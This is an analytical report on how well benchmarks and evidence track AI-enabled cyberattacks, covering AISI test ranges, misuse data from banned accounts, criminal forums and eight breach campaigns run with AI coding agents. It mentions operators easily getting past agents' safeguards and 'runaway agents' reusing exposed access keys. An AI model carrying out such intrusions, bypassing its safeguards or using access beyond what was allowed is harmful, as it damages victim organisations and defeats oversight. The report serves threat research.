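| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

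The cost of these attacks fell quickly too. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median cost and time to solve Zero Energy fell from $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra to $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run, which cost $50.

The main limit of the early ranges was that they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model could try one noisy approach after another until something worked. A real intruder who did that might lose access within minutes. Zero Energy only partly addresses this. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team watching and responding. It also had no cloud systems and no real users for the models to deceive. A set-up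 error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though they still had no login credentials.

How much this matters depends on the victim. The Last Ones is much closer to a small company where nobody reads the alerts than to a bank with a security team on duty all night. Small, neglected networks are also where cheap attacks at scale would do their damage. So for the critics' purposes, AISI's easiest company range may be more informative, even though it skips the first step.

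AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a second measure, which the institute calls a time horizon. Human experts' working times set the length of each task, and the horizon is the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/*d*).

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time, *d*, at eight months, or almost threefold growth a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

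The measure no longer has enough long tasks to gauge the strongest models. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. AISI also limits how much text a model can process per task, because without the limit success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon.

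Even with longer tasks, the time horizon would be a poor measure of a model's ability to carry out mass attacks, because it is the length of the longest job the model can do reliably. Trying stolen passwords at a thousand companies is a thousand very short jobs, and a model could get better at organising them without its time horizon increasing.

### What happens when someone fights back

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding an AI defender to previously undefended simulated networks. Without a defender, an AI attacker captured between 41% and 100% of its targets. When a second AI agent tried to secure the machines and remove the intruder during the attack, the attacker's success fell to between 0% and 55%.

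On simulated networks of six and 30 machines, the best defence completely stopped an attacker that had fully succeeded without it. On a simulated business network, the defence slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and cut the number of captured machines by 45%. But when a smaller model defended that network, the attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defence. The smaller model spotted the intruder ten times faster than the larger one, but then failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out.

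Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company with an interest in showing that AI defenders work. The conditions also favoured the defence, and in one arrangement a single agent had full control of every machine on the network. The larger model took four to 15 minutes to put its first protections in place, whereas the organisations in Verizon's data took a median of 43 days to fully fix a known exploited flaw. The experiment shows that undefended ranges can badly overstate an attacker's chances against a company that responds at once, but it provides little evidence about the many companies that respond more slowly.

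AI models also seem to be improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at exploiting flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on tasks that involved finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks, the two models scored 52% and 51%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't break into fully hardened targets. This is compatible with its success on Zero Energy, where it had a head start and nobody was watching, but it is a reason not to treat AISI's result as proof that strong defences no longer work.

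### If hard exploits become cheap

Results from 2026 weaken the contrast critics draw between the sophisticated exploits that the tests measure and the cheap methods that criminals use. RAND's agent spent less than $20 solving challenges that had defeated nearly everyone a few months earlier. In a less artificial example from AISI, one model found a five-step way to exploit the insecure setting in AISI's own cloud environment for under £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Under the definitions used here, the setting was a misconfiguration, supposedly the easy kind of weakness, but exploiting it took considerable skill.

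AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best freely downloadable models of mid-2026 four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. Developers can't monitor or withdraw downloadable models once people have them. These models can also be cheaper to use. A long run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

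These prices are per attempt, and DeepSeek's model got less far. In a fairer comparison, on tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. AISI warns that its estimate of the gap doesn't show whether open models will match the later jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview.

If this continues, difficult tests may predict mass attacks after all. Once a model can write exploits for a few dollars, criminals can afford to use them on victims who were never worth an expert's time, so a high score on a hard test indicates a risk to small companies as well as governments. This seems the best argument for keeping hard exploit tests, and it is stronger than it was a year ago.

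That argument doesn't make a low score reassuring, though. In 2024, the best model in the original Cybench tests solved only 17.5% of the puzzles, while AI-written phishing emails did about as well as emails written by human experts. A threshold based only on hard exploits would have given no warning of this phishing ability.

The experiments also do little to correct the benchmarks' mix of tasks. RAND's trial covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding flaws, so it measured how much AI helps novices with roughly the same kinds of work that benchmarks cover. The phishing studies cover some of what benchmarks leave out, but they are small and separate, and researchers don't repeat them for each new model as they do with benchmark puzzles.

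Cheap exploitation could make stolen passwords more important. In the offers that Verizon examined, access to an ordinary company account cost about $700. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy at a median cost of $168. The comparison is loose, because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards and no security team was trying to stop it. But if working through a network costs less than getting into it, buying a password becomes the more expensive part of the attack, and the part attackers have most reason to improve.

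### Passwords, scale and other gaps

None of these experiments measured entry with bought passwords across many real organisations. Such an experiment would have to measure how many of the passwords still worked, how many accounts had a second login check, how often anyone noticed, and how much an AI agent improved on the simple automated tools that criminals already use. Without that last comparison, it would measure the agent's success rate but not its uplift.

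Almost none of these experiments measure how well attacks work at scale. They measure the chance of success against one network or recipient, not how many attempts an attacker can make before someone blocks the accounts, warns other victims or changes the defences. A 1% success rate on the first hundred targets may fall by the ten-thousandth.

The studies here also lack a controlled trial of complete beginners using the agents of late 2026. Aguirre and colleagues tested beginners with chatbots that are now more than a year old, RAND's retest had no beginners, and Yu and colleagues' participants had penetration-testing experience. This gap is the easiest to close because RAND already has the challenges, along with results from people who worked without AI.

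Testing passwords is harder but possible. Companies already let outsiders send simulated phishing emails to their staff. A group of companies could agree to let testers check employees' leaked passwords, once with ordinary tools and once with an AI agent, and publish the difference. Even a few dozen companies would give a better estimate than anyone has now.

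## What accounts banned for misuse show

Experiments measure what people can do with a model when a researcher asks them to try. AI companies can also see what attackers ask models to do in practice, at least among the users they catch. Two published analyses cover Claude accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity, one in Verizon's 2026 breach report and one by Anthropic.

Verizon's and Anthropic's analyses use nearly the same accounts, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence. Anthropic gave Verizon 11 months of data on 793 attackers. Anthropic's own study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), extended the period to a full year (March 2025 to March 2026) and covered 832 accounts. Verizon focused on how unusual the attackers' techniques were, and Anthropic on which accounts were most worrying.

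Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators. It summarised each account's activity and matched the summaries to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations. The 832 accounts include only banned accounts with enough detail to classify. The same label can also cover quite different behaviour, because an account counted as using a technique whether Claude wrote code for it or carried it out.

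### What the accounts asked for

Most of the activity was preparation for an attack:

| Use of AI | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, such as malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening the victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

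Of the 574 accounts that developed capabilities, 560 worked on malware. In Verizon's version of the data, the median account asked for help with about 15 techniques, and a few asked for help with 40 or 50.

Verizon also looked separately at requests about getting into a network. Phishing made up 44% of these, though it began only 16% of real breaches. Exploiting flaws made up 32%, about the same share as in real breaches.

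All this interest in phishing hasn't obviously led to more successful phishing. A year earlier, Verizon had found that AI-assisted text in malicious emails had doubled, yet phishing's share of breaches has barely moved in several years. Verizon suspects that AI improves less experienced groups' English without making their emails much more likely to work. That may be right for attacks on companies, but Verizon's data can't show whether AI has helped criminals defraud individuals. The number of phishing breaches could also have increased while their share stayed flat, if other kinds of breach grew as well.

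### Familiar techniques

Verizon checked whether attackers were using AI for techniques that are rare in practice. For each technique observed in the banned accounts, it counted how many of the known malicious programs and hacking tools listed by MITRE already used it. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the 9,897 observations involved a technique used by only one listed program or none.

So most of these attackers wanted help with things that dozens of existing tools already do. Verizon concludes that AI's main effect so far has been to automate and scale techniques that defenders already know how to detect. Verizon's executive summary calls the 2.5% a share of "AI-assisted malware observations", which could suggest that someone examined finished malware, but the figure in the full report is based on techniques that appeared in the records of banned accounts.

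The measure is much less informative about exploits, because ATT&CK's categories are broad. Breaking into a public web server counts as the same technique whether the attacker uses a ten-year-old flaw or a zero-day. Even the zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI could count as a common technique. The 2.5% is good evidence that attackers weren't asking for unusual kinds of attack, but it doesn't show whether they were finding new flaws.

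### How Anthropic scores risk

Anthropic gives each account a score from 0 to 100, which it calls the AI Risk Enablement Score. The score adds three components:

risk score = attacker's threat profile + model's contribution to the harm + observed or potential impact.

Traditional risk equations instead multiply factors, for example threat × vulnerability × impact, so the product is zero if any factor is zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack that lacks an essential ingredient will fail.

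Guru and colleagues added the components of the score instead of multiplying them because they wanted to notice accounts before every component was present. Multiplying would give a zero to someone who has used Claude to build working malware but has no known victim, and to an inexperienced user who accidentally produced a self-spreading exploit without meaning any harm.

Adding the components can give the same score to accounts with different chances of success. Suppose each component runs from 0 to 10, and one account scores 9, 9 and 0 while another scores 6, 6 and 6. Both totals are 18, but the products are 0 and 216. Only the second account has everything it needs for a successful attack. Adding is a sensible way to decide whom to investigate first, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that a high total doesn't mean a high chance of success. An estimate of expected harm therefore can't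 use the total as the chance of success.

The score is also a poor indicator of low-effort attacks. Spear phishing and credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries leaked passwords on many accounts, were each about equally common among the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts. Someone whose account has a low score could still do a lot of damage by repeating one of these attacks often enough.

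### Skill matters less than hands-on use

An attacker's technical skill only weakly predicted the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the total, to avoid correlating it with itself, and found a correlation of 0.28. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of 0.27 with its score. Squared, these correlations mean that each factor accounts for only 7% or 8% of the variation.

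According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Choice of interface didn't distinguish the two groups either, and 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code.

Attackers' actions inside a network were a better sign of risk than the number of techniques they used. The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to another within a network, had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Techniques such as logging in to other machines remotely and copying passwords from a machine's memory were three to five times as common in the highest-risk group. The account behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 scored 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk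 accounts used more.

Accounts that used lateral movement or copied passwords may have scored higher partly because Guru and colleagues give those activities some of the highest risk weights in their scoring. They removed skill to avoid this kind of circularity, but they describe no similar check for lateral movement. It's reasonable to worry more about someone moving through a victim's network than about someone polishing a script, but the scores aren't independent evidence that those accounts did more damage.

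The low correlation for skill may understate how much skill matters among attackers in general. The sample leaves out dabblers who made one vague request and experts who avoided detection, and removing both ends of a range usually weakens a correlation.

### From 33% to 56%

The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Fewer than 1% of the 793 attackers in Verizon's version were rated high or critical, so almost all of that rise seems to be accounts moving from low to medium.

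The attackers' requests changed much less than their risk ratings. The share of riskier accounts rose 1.7-fold, but the median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Account discovery, in which an intruder looks for valid accounts inside a network, rose by 8.9%, and automated removal of data rose by 6.2%. Phishing fell by 8.6% and capability development by 12%. These small changes fit Anthropic's view that attackers are using AI more after they break in.

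The jump may have occurred because many accounts were close to the boundary between low and medium, so a modest increase in scores moved a lot of them across it. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. There was probably some real change, but the jump doesn't mean that attackers became 1.7 times as dangerous. Guru and colleagues also list growing numbers of attackers among their findings, but the jump can't show this because it describes the mix of accounts within a selected sample.

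### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI and Google mostly describe individual cases, so their reports can't confirm Anthropic's percentages. But OpenAI reached a similar conclusion to Anthropic's about familiar techniques. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scams and influence campaigns as well as hacking. The company found that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster, without gaining new offensive abilities from its models. One organised scam network, apparently in Cambodia, had tried to use AI to do its existing work more efficiently and with fewer mistakes.

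Some of OpenAI's cases resemble the accounts in Anthropic's data. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes Russian-speaking criminals who tried to develop password stealers and malware for controlling other people's computers. In another case, OpenAI banned a group that used ChatGPT for phishing and scripting. At least one email address used to register an account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Anthropic's percentages don't include this kind of link to real attacks.

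A reader's impression of AI misuse depends on which cases a report covers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) mostly covers scams and covert influence campaigns, so someone who read only that report would think misuse was mainly deception. Reading only Anthropic's report would leave the impression that it was mainly malware.

Google can draw on both Mandiant's investigations and the use of its Gemini models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that in late 2025 attackers were using AI to work more productively on reconnaissance, social engineering and malware. State-backed groups also used it to research publicly known flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*.

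Google's other findings are less reassuring. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), an earlier edition from Google Threat Intelligence Group, described attackers deploying malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running. By May 2026 the group was describing "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers, and its findings that month included the zero-day exploit. OpenAI's more reassuring conclusion dates from October 2025, so the two companies may have been describing different stages of attackers' use of AI.

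### What criminals tell each other

Criminal forums provide evidence that doesn't depend on a provider catching anyone. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used a University of Cambridge archive of cybercrime forums to collect 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that contained AI-related terms. They analysed about 3,200 of these threads closely, and one of the three researchers read more than 20,000 further discussions.

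The researchers doubted that AI helped forum members much. Beginners got little out of it because they couldn't tell which part of the code had failed or explain what they wanted fixed. They could also get finished scripts from other members. People who could already program saved time, mostly on ordinary coding. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new software flaw.

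Chatbots marketed to criminals attracted a lot of excitement and many requests for free access, but hardly any reports of success. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". AI made more difference in businesses that were already heavily automated, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. Even there, users complained about falling profits and how much work people still had to do.

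The forums also offer some evidence that safeguards help. After late 2024, members complained that workarounds were hard to find and often stopped working within days. A determined attacker can still get past a safeguard, but it is harder to build a large operation around a commercial model when workarounds keep failing.

Hughes and colleagues later extended the sample to July 2026. From January, forum members adopted Claude widely, but still mainly for ordinary programming. Beginners kept complaining that they couldn't get anything useful from it, and members often announced finished AI-assisted projects that they couldn't sell.

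Hughes and colleagues found only three earlier studies with data from forums. One covered 160 threads and also found very little successful use of specialised criminal models. In another, carried out in 2023, Lin and colleagues examined 212 services offering models with their safeguards bypassed, and got basic exploit code and phishing material out of them. This shows that researchers can make such tools work, but not that customers could, or that the results were better than the scripts customers already had.

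Public forums are also a limited sample, because they leave out closed groups and someone with a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that real success would normally create a market for tools, guides and support, and they didn't find one. This argument is fairly strong for ordinary criminals who sell to each other, but weak for a small, skilled group that doesn't need customers.

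The forum evidence seems to conflict with the trials in which novices gained more from AI than technical people did. This may be because a trial participant has a set task and limited time, whereas a beginner on a forum can choose an easier crime or use someone else's finished tool. AI could therefore help beginners a lot with a particular task without making much difference to the crimes they can carry out.

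### Who is missing from the data

If criminals mostly use AI for ordinary programming, their use looks much like everyone else's, and a provider has little reason to ban them. Malware is easier to recognise, so the 69% figure for capability development is probably higher than it would be among all criminals who use Claude. Simple attacks are likely to be underrepresented, because a polite email to a supplier can look innocent even when it is part of a fraud. Selecting accounts with detailed records probably also raised the median number of techniques.

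The data cover only one provider, while attackers often use several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. Someone could write malware with Claude and then use a downloadable model, or no AI at all, inside the victim's network. The 6.5% figure for lateral movement is therefore a poor estimate of how many attackers use AI for it. Since most of the banned accounts had used a coding tool, it isn't surprising that so much of their activity involved writing code.

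The biggest gap in the published percentages is that they don't show how many of the 832 accounts were used to break into anything, how many victims there were or what the damage cost. A script that never worked counts the same as one that let an intruder steal all of a company's files. Verizon's breach records don't fill this gap, because nobody has published a match between the accounts and the breaches, and the two datasets overlap by only about eight months.

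### What this means for exploit-heavy tests

Requests for help with getting in partly support the critics, because phishing was more common than exploitation and the standard public benchmarks don't test phishing. The familiar techniques also support them, since an attacker who wants help with something that 55 known programs already do may not need a model that scores high on hard exploits. But exploitation still made up nearly a third of the requests for help with getting in, so the records don't justify dropping exploit tests.

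The best argument for hard exploit tests is still that they give early warning, whereas records of misuse show what attackers have already done. Anthropic's data end in March 2026, the month before it announced Mythos Preview. Attackers had little reason to ask for new exploits while the available models were bad at writing them. That may change now that models are good at it, and Google's zero-day case suggests that some attackers have already started.

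Both sides pay surprisingly little attention to malware. About two thirds of the banned accounts worked on it, but resource development, the ATT&CK tactic that includes writing malware, made up at most 5% of the tasks in any of the six benchmarks that Missotten and colleagues mapped. Their mapping can also be compared with the requests for later stages of an attack:

| Tactic | Share of observations in banned accounts | Share of tasks, range across the six benchmarks |
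|---|---|---|
| Privilege escalation | 2.4% | 0% to 21% |
| Lateral movement | 0.7% | 0% to 11% |
| Exfiltration | 2.8% | 0% to 9% |
| Impact | 2.8% | 0% to 7% |

These stages already make up a far larger share of some benchmarks than of attackers' requests. That may be reasonable, because a test that matched the requests would include almost no lateral movement, the activity that Anthropic found most closely associated with high risk. This supports using cyber ranges more than it supports adding exploit puzzles. Ranges would still miss the most common kind of misuse in these accounts, in which a person asks for help building a tool and then uses it somewhere the provider can't see.

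## Reported break-ins carried out with AI agents

Unlike the data on banned accounts, case reports start from the break-in itself or from files the attacker left behind. Since August 2025, AI companies and security firms have described around a dozen campaigns in which AI agents helped attack real organisations. Eight of them have enough public detail to compare, and there is no public evidence that any of these depended on a zero-day.

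### Spies, a ransomware group and a beginner

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002 and linked to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into only a few. Guru and colleagues report that it broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Claude Code did the hands-on work, from reconnaissance to taking the data, and chose what to collect. In its original announcement, Anthropic said the AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

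Anthropic had already described a cruder case that August. A single user used Claude Code to steal data from and extort healthcare providers, government bodies, emergency services and religious institutions (The Japan Times, 2025). The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, another attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies. The security company Gambit recovered the attacker's chat logs, and VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* lists Gambit's figures. The attacker typed 1,088 prompts and the AI executed 5,317 commands, about five per prompt. Claude accounted for roughly 75% of the commands run on victims' machines. The attacker also used an OpenAI model to analyse data from 305 internal servers and produce almost 2,600 reports. Reading all that data would once have seriously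 slowed down a person working alone.

Gambit also found a server belonging to a ransomware group called Aur0ra. It held 28 chat sessions with an agent from Cursor, a coding tool. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* reports that the group used the agent against ten organisations in April and May 2026. Aur0ra was already a criminal business, and it gave the agent parts of its work, including some of the credential theft.

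The least skilled operator in these cases, who came to light in June 2026, had installed Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex agent on servers he had taken over. The owner of one server contacted OALABS, a security research group, which recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions. The group's report, *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, describes breaches of at least 14 companies. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, he often gave only vague instructions, and Claude worked out which services were exposed, looked for flaws, wrote the exploit code and checked that it had worked. He also got past most of the agents' safeguards easily.

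In October 2026, CrowdStrike warned that low-skilled hackers would probably become much more dangerous over the next 12 months. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) summarises the report behind the warning, which covers four groups. Two had built sophisticated software around their AI models. The other two used simple set-ups and still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concludes that an attacker's budget for model use limits the scale of their attacks, and that complicated engineering isn't necessary.

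A simple set-up doesn't prove that its user is a beginner, since an expert may choose one because it works. The OALABS case is better evidence for CrowdStrike's warning because the logs show what the operator typed. But it is only one case, and the beginners in Hughes and colleagues' forum study, by contrast, got little out of Claude.

### Thousands of credentials in six hours

In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *From Prompting to Autonomy*, its account of AI misuse in the second quarter of 2026. It describes an attacker, probably after money, who used a team of agents to collect thousands of credentials in under six hours. *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (Riley, 2026) adds that the attacker had broken into an organisation's cloud systems before setting up the agents there. The agents then scanned for and harvested credentials belonging to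 third parties, and they fixed their own technical problems as they went. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the organisation's own addresses.

The six hours cover the harvesting but not the original break-in. The number of victims may be smaller than the number of credentials, which is in the thousands, because one company can have hundreds of credentials and some may not work.

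Google said in the same report that it hadn't seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets. Two weeks later, Gambit described a campaign that came close to being fully autonomous.

### Card theft from online shops

*AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026), a report by Gambit, describes an attacker who had been using AI agents against online retailers since July. Between 10 and 15 September, the attacker started 105 attack projects and got into at least 27 companies. Successful break-ins usually took the agents less than a day.

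The attacker took more than 600,000 card records, all from two of the 27 companies. Elsewhere, the attacker tried to plant *skimmers*, scripts that copy customers' card details at checkout. Gambit first reported skimmers at five companies. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) gives a later count of 19 named victims and more than 100 other websites. The attacker typed 1,951 prompts in all, only a few per target. Cheap Chinese models did the scanning and many of the attacks, while Claude Opus 4.6 managed the campaign and attacked some targets directly.

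In October, Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) described an even less hands-on operator. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, had searched the web for exposed control panels of an open-source attack agent. He found about two dozen in malicious use and could watch the attacks as they happened. One Chinese-speaking user had used the agents to target more than 1,200 websites and had broken into those of more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. NorForge didn't name the victims, so Reuters identified them by reviewing the hacker's activity. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker had taken, so some of these cases may be incidents and not breaches in Verizon's sense.

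The newest case is from November. SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) reports the theft of 737,793 card numbers from three payment companies. The attacker had run a scanning agent against 26 payment and affiliate businesses over nine days. More than 400,000 of the cards hadn't expired, and about 185,000 came with security codes, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026). SOCRadar has only medium confidence that agents also carried out the theft, and it hasn't seen the cards on sale.

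### Do any of the reports describe the same campaign?

The retailer campaign and the attacks on 1,200 websites may be the work of one person. Gambit published its report on 22 September, while the attacker it described was still active. According to InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026), the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare said that the attacker kept setting up new servers after the report. EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026) dates the start of NorForge's campaign to 25 September, three days after Gambit's report.

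Both operators also used Chinese and mainly attacked online shops. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний*, lists the same attack agent and DeepSeek model that Gambit found. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Breach 100+ Firms for $50 Each, NorForge Reports*, adds that the agents left tools behind for later card skimming, which was also the aim in Gambit's case.

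This could easily be one operator starting again on new servers. But NorForge found about two dozen malicious users of the same agent, so the shared agent is weak evidence of a single operator, and no investigator appears to have publicly linked the two campaigns. The payment processor case is a weaker match. Its attacker used two of the same tools as Gambit's and also stole cards, but targeted a different kind of business.

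These three campaigns could therefore have one, two or three operators, so it is risky to add up their victims or to treat them as three separate signs that many criminals now work this way. The investigators also overlap, since Gambit is the source for three of the eight cases.

### The eight campaigns compared

| Campaign | Way in | Operator | Agents' share of the work | Known victims | Attacker's cost and reported loss |
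|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage, disclosed November 2025 | Software flaws, then stolen passwords | Skilled, state-backed group | 80–90% (Anthropic's estimate) | A few of about 30 targets | Cost unknown; data stolen |
| Mexican government, December 2025 to February 2026 | First step unclear; 20 known flaws targeted | One person, skill unclear | About 75% of remote commands | 9 public bodies | Cost unknown; a reported 195 million records |
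| Aur0ra ransomware, April and May 2026 | Unclear; agent helped steal credentials | Established criminal group | Part of it | 6 or 7 of 10 targets | Unknown |
| Beginner with two coding agents, June 2026 | Known flaws and passwords found on the way | Very little skill | Nearly all technical work | At least 14 companies | Cost unknown; company data, plus an attempted $4 million theft |
| Six-hour harvest, reported September 2026 | Unknown; the break-in came before the agents | Unknown | Nearly all of the harvesting | Unknown number | Cost unknown; thousands of credentials |
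| Online retailers, from July 2026 | Website weaknesses, mostly unspecified | A few prompts per target | Almost all | At least 27 companies in six days, dozens more since July | $12,000–18,000; over 600,000 cards |
| 1,200 websites, from September 2026 | Website weaknesses, mostly unspecified | Did almost nothing by hand | Almost all | Over 100 companies | About $5,000; loss not established |
| Payment processors, November 2026 | At least one known flaw | One operator, skill unclear | All of the scanning, probably the theft | 3 companies lost cards | About $3 per scan; 737,793 cards |

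The percentages in the agents' share column aren't comparable, because Anthropic estimated the share of a whole operation, while Gambit counted commands on victims' machines. A person who chooses the target and decides how to make money from it may do the most important part of the operation while typing very few commands.

None of the cases includes a figure for the money lost. Stolen cards have value only if someone uses or sells them before the bank cancels them. The attackers' costs are much better known because their bills for AI use were on their own servers.

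### What $3, $25 and $50 pay for

Of the three headline prices, $3, $25 and $50, only NorForge's $50 is the price of a successful break-in. The other two are average prices per scan. *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Payment Cards From Three Payment Processors* (Faisal, 2026) reports a bill of $75.77 for 24 scans, or about $3 each. Gambit's scans averaged $25.46 and ranged from $3.13 to $79.31.

The two kinds of price are connected:

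cost per break-in = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed.

Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) gives a cost of around $5 per attempt in NorForge's case. With about 100 successes in 1,200 attempts, that is $60 per break-in, close to NorForge's rounded figure of $50. In Gambit's case, 27 of 105 projects succeeded. If each project needed one scan, scanning alone cost about $99 per company, four times the figure in the headline.

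Even that figure leaves out the cost of servers, the models' work after the scan and the operator's time. Gambit's estimate for the whole retailer campaign, $12,000 to $18,000, is the most useful of these numbers because it includes more of the expenses. It is still very little for two large card thefts and access to dozens of companies. RAND's result of under $20 for a set of hacking challenges was a fair indication of what real attackers would soon pay.

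### Known flaws, passwords and open settings

Three of the eight campaigns clearly used known flaws: the Mexican case, the 14 companies and the payment processors. ThreatRoundup calls the methods against the payment processors "nothing exotic" and names React2Shell, a 2025 flaw in web software. The beginner's agent wrote exploits for flaws that were already public, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation*. Writing such exploits takes some skill, which the agent supplied.

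Attackers stole or searched for credentials in at least four cases, mostly after getting in. These were the cases involving the espionage group, Aur0ra, the beginner and Google's six-hour attacker. A ninth case, reported in less detail, relied on accounts from early on. Paubox, an email security company, describes agents that compromised 85 user accounts in the first four days of July 2026 and took more than 2,500 personnel records, before the operation spread to at least seven energy companies. Agents can also use other people's credentials without a criminal directing them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's runaway agents had reused access keys that people had left exposed online.

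None of the reports lists an insecure setting as the main way into a victim's systems. However, investigators found several of the attackers because they had left their own servers or control panels open to the internet.

The retailer and 1,200-website campaigns don't fit these categories well. Agents probed each site for whatever weakness it had, and some of those weaknesses were probably mistakes in a company's own code. Such a mistake is new because nobody has published it, but it isn't a zero-day in a product that thousands of companies use. Penetration testers routinely find flaws like this, but searching 1,200 small shops for them seems to have become practical only recently.

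Criminals may not need agents to exploit well-known flaws in popular software. Check Point Research describes Bissa Scanner, an operation that used React2Shell to break into more than 900 systems, several times as many victims as in any of the reported agent campaigns. Ordinary automated scanning did the exploiting, and AI played only a supporting role. Agents are probably most useful against targets where a fixed script fails and the attacker has to adapt.

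The critics are therefore right that cheap attacks at scale can do damage without a new exploit. But they usually say that attackers use passwords and deception instead, while the largest agent campaigns mostly used weaknesses in websites. The exception is a new zero-day exploit that Google believes a criminal group developed with AI. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) calls it the first of its kind.

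### Would existing benchmarks have tested the right abilities?

The benchmarks partly match these break-ins. CVE-Bench uses known web flaws similar to those the beginner's agent exploited and to at least part of the payment processor case, so a model that did well on it would have deserved attention. PACEbench, which mixes vulnerable and secured machines, is even closer to the task of picking out weak shops from a long list. The critics' claim that exploit tests have little to do with cheap attacks doesn't hold for these campaigns.

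The way people read the scores is a bigger problem. NorForge's attacker succeeded on about one site in twelve, or 8%, which at $5 an attempt was enough to get into more than 100 companies. If a model solved 8% of a benchmark, its developer might reasonably report that it had failed nearly every task. For cheap attacks, the score has to be read together with the price of an attempt and the number of targets available.

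Most benchmarks also give a model one target at a time. The retailer campaign ran for months and handled dozens of companies a day at its busiest, and the agents had to keep track of which sites they had already entered. A more realistic test would give a model a fixed budget and several hundred simulated sites, most of them properly secured, and count how many it got into.

Tests that record only success or failure also don't measure speed. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told SiliconANGLE that an agent working for a group called Vault Panda had run 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, about one every three seconds. A security team that takes an hour to react to an alarm would have responded after the operation ended. AISI now reports how long its ranges take, but few public benchmarks report time.

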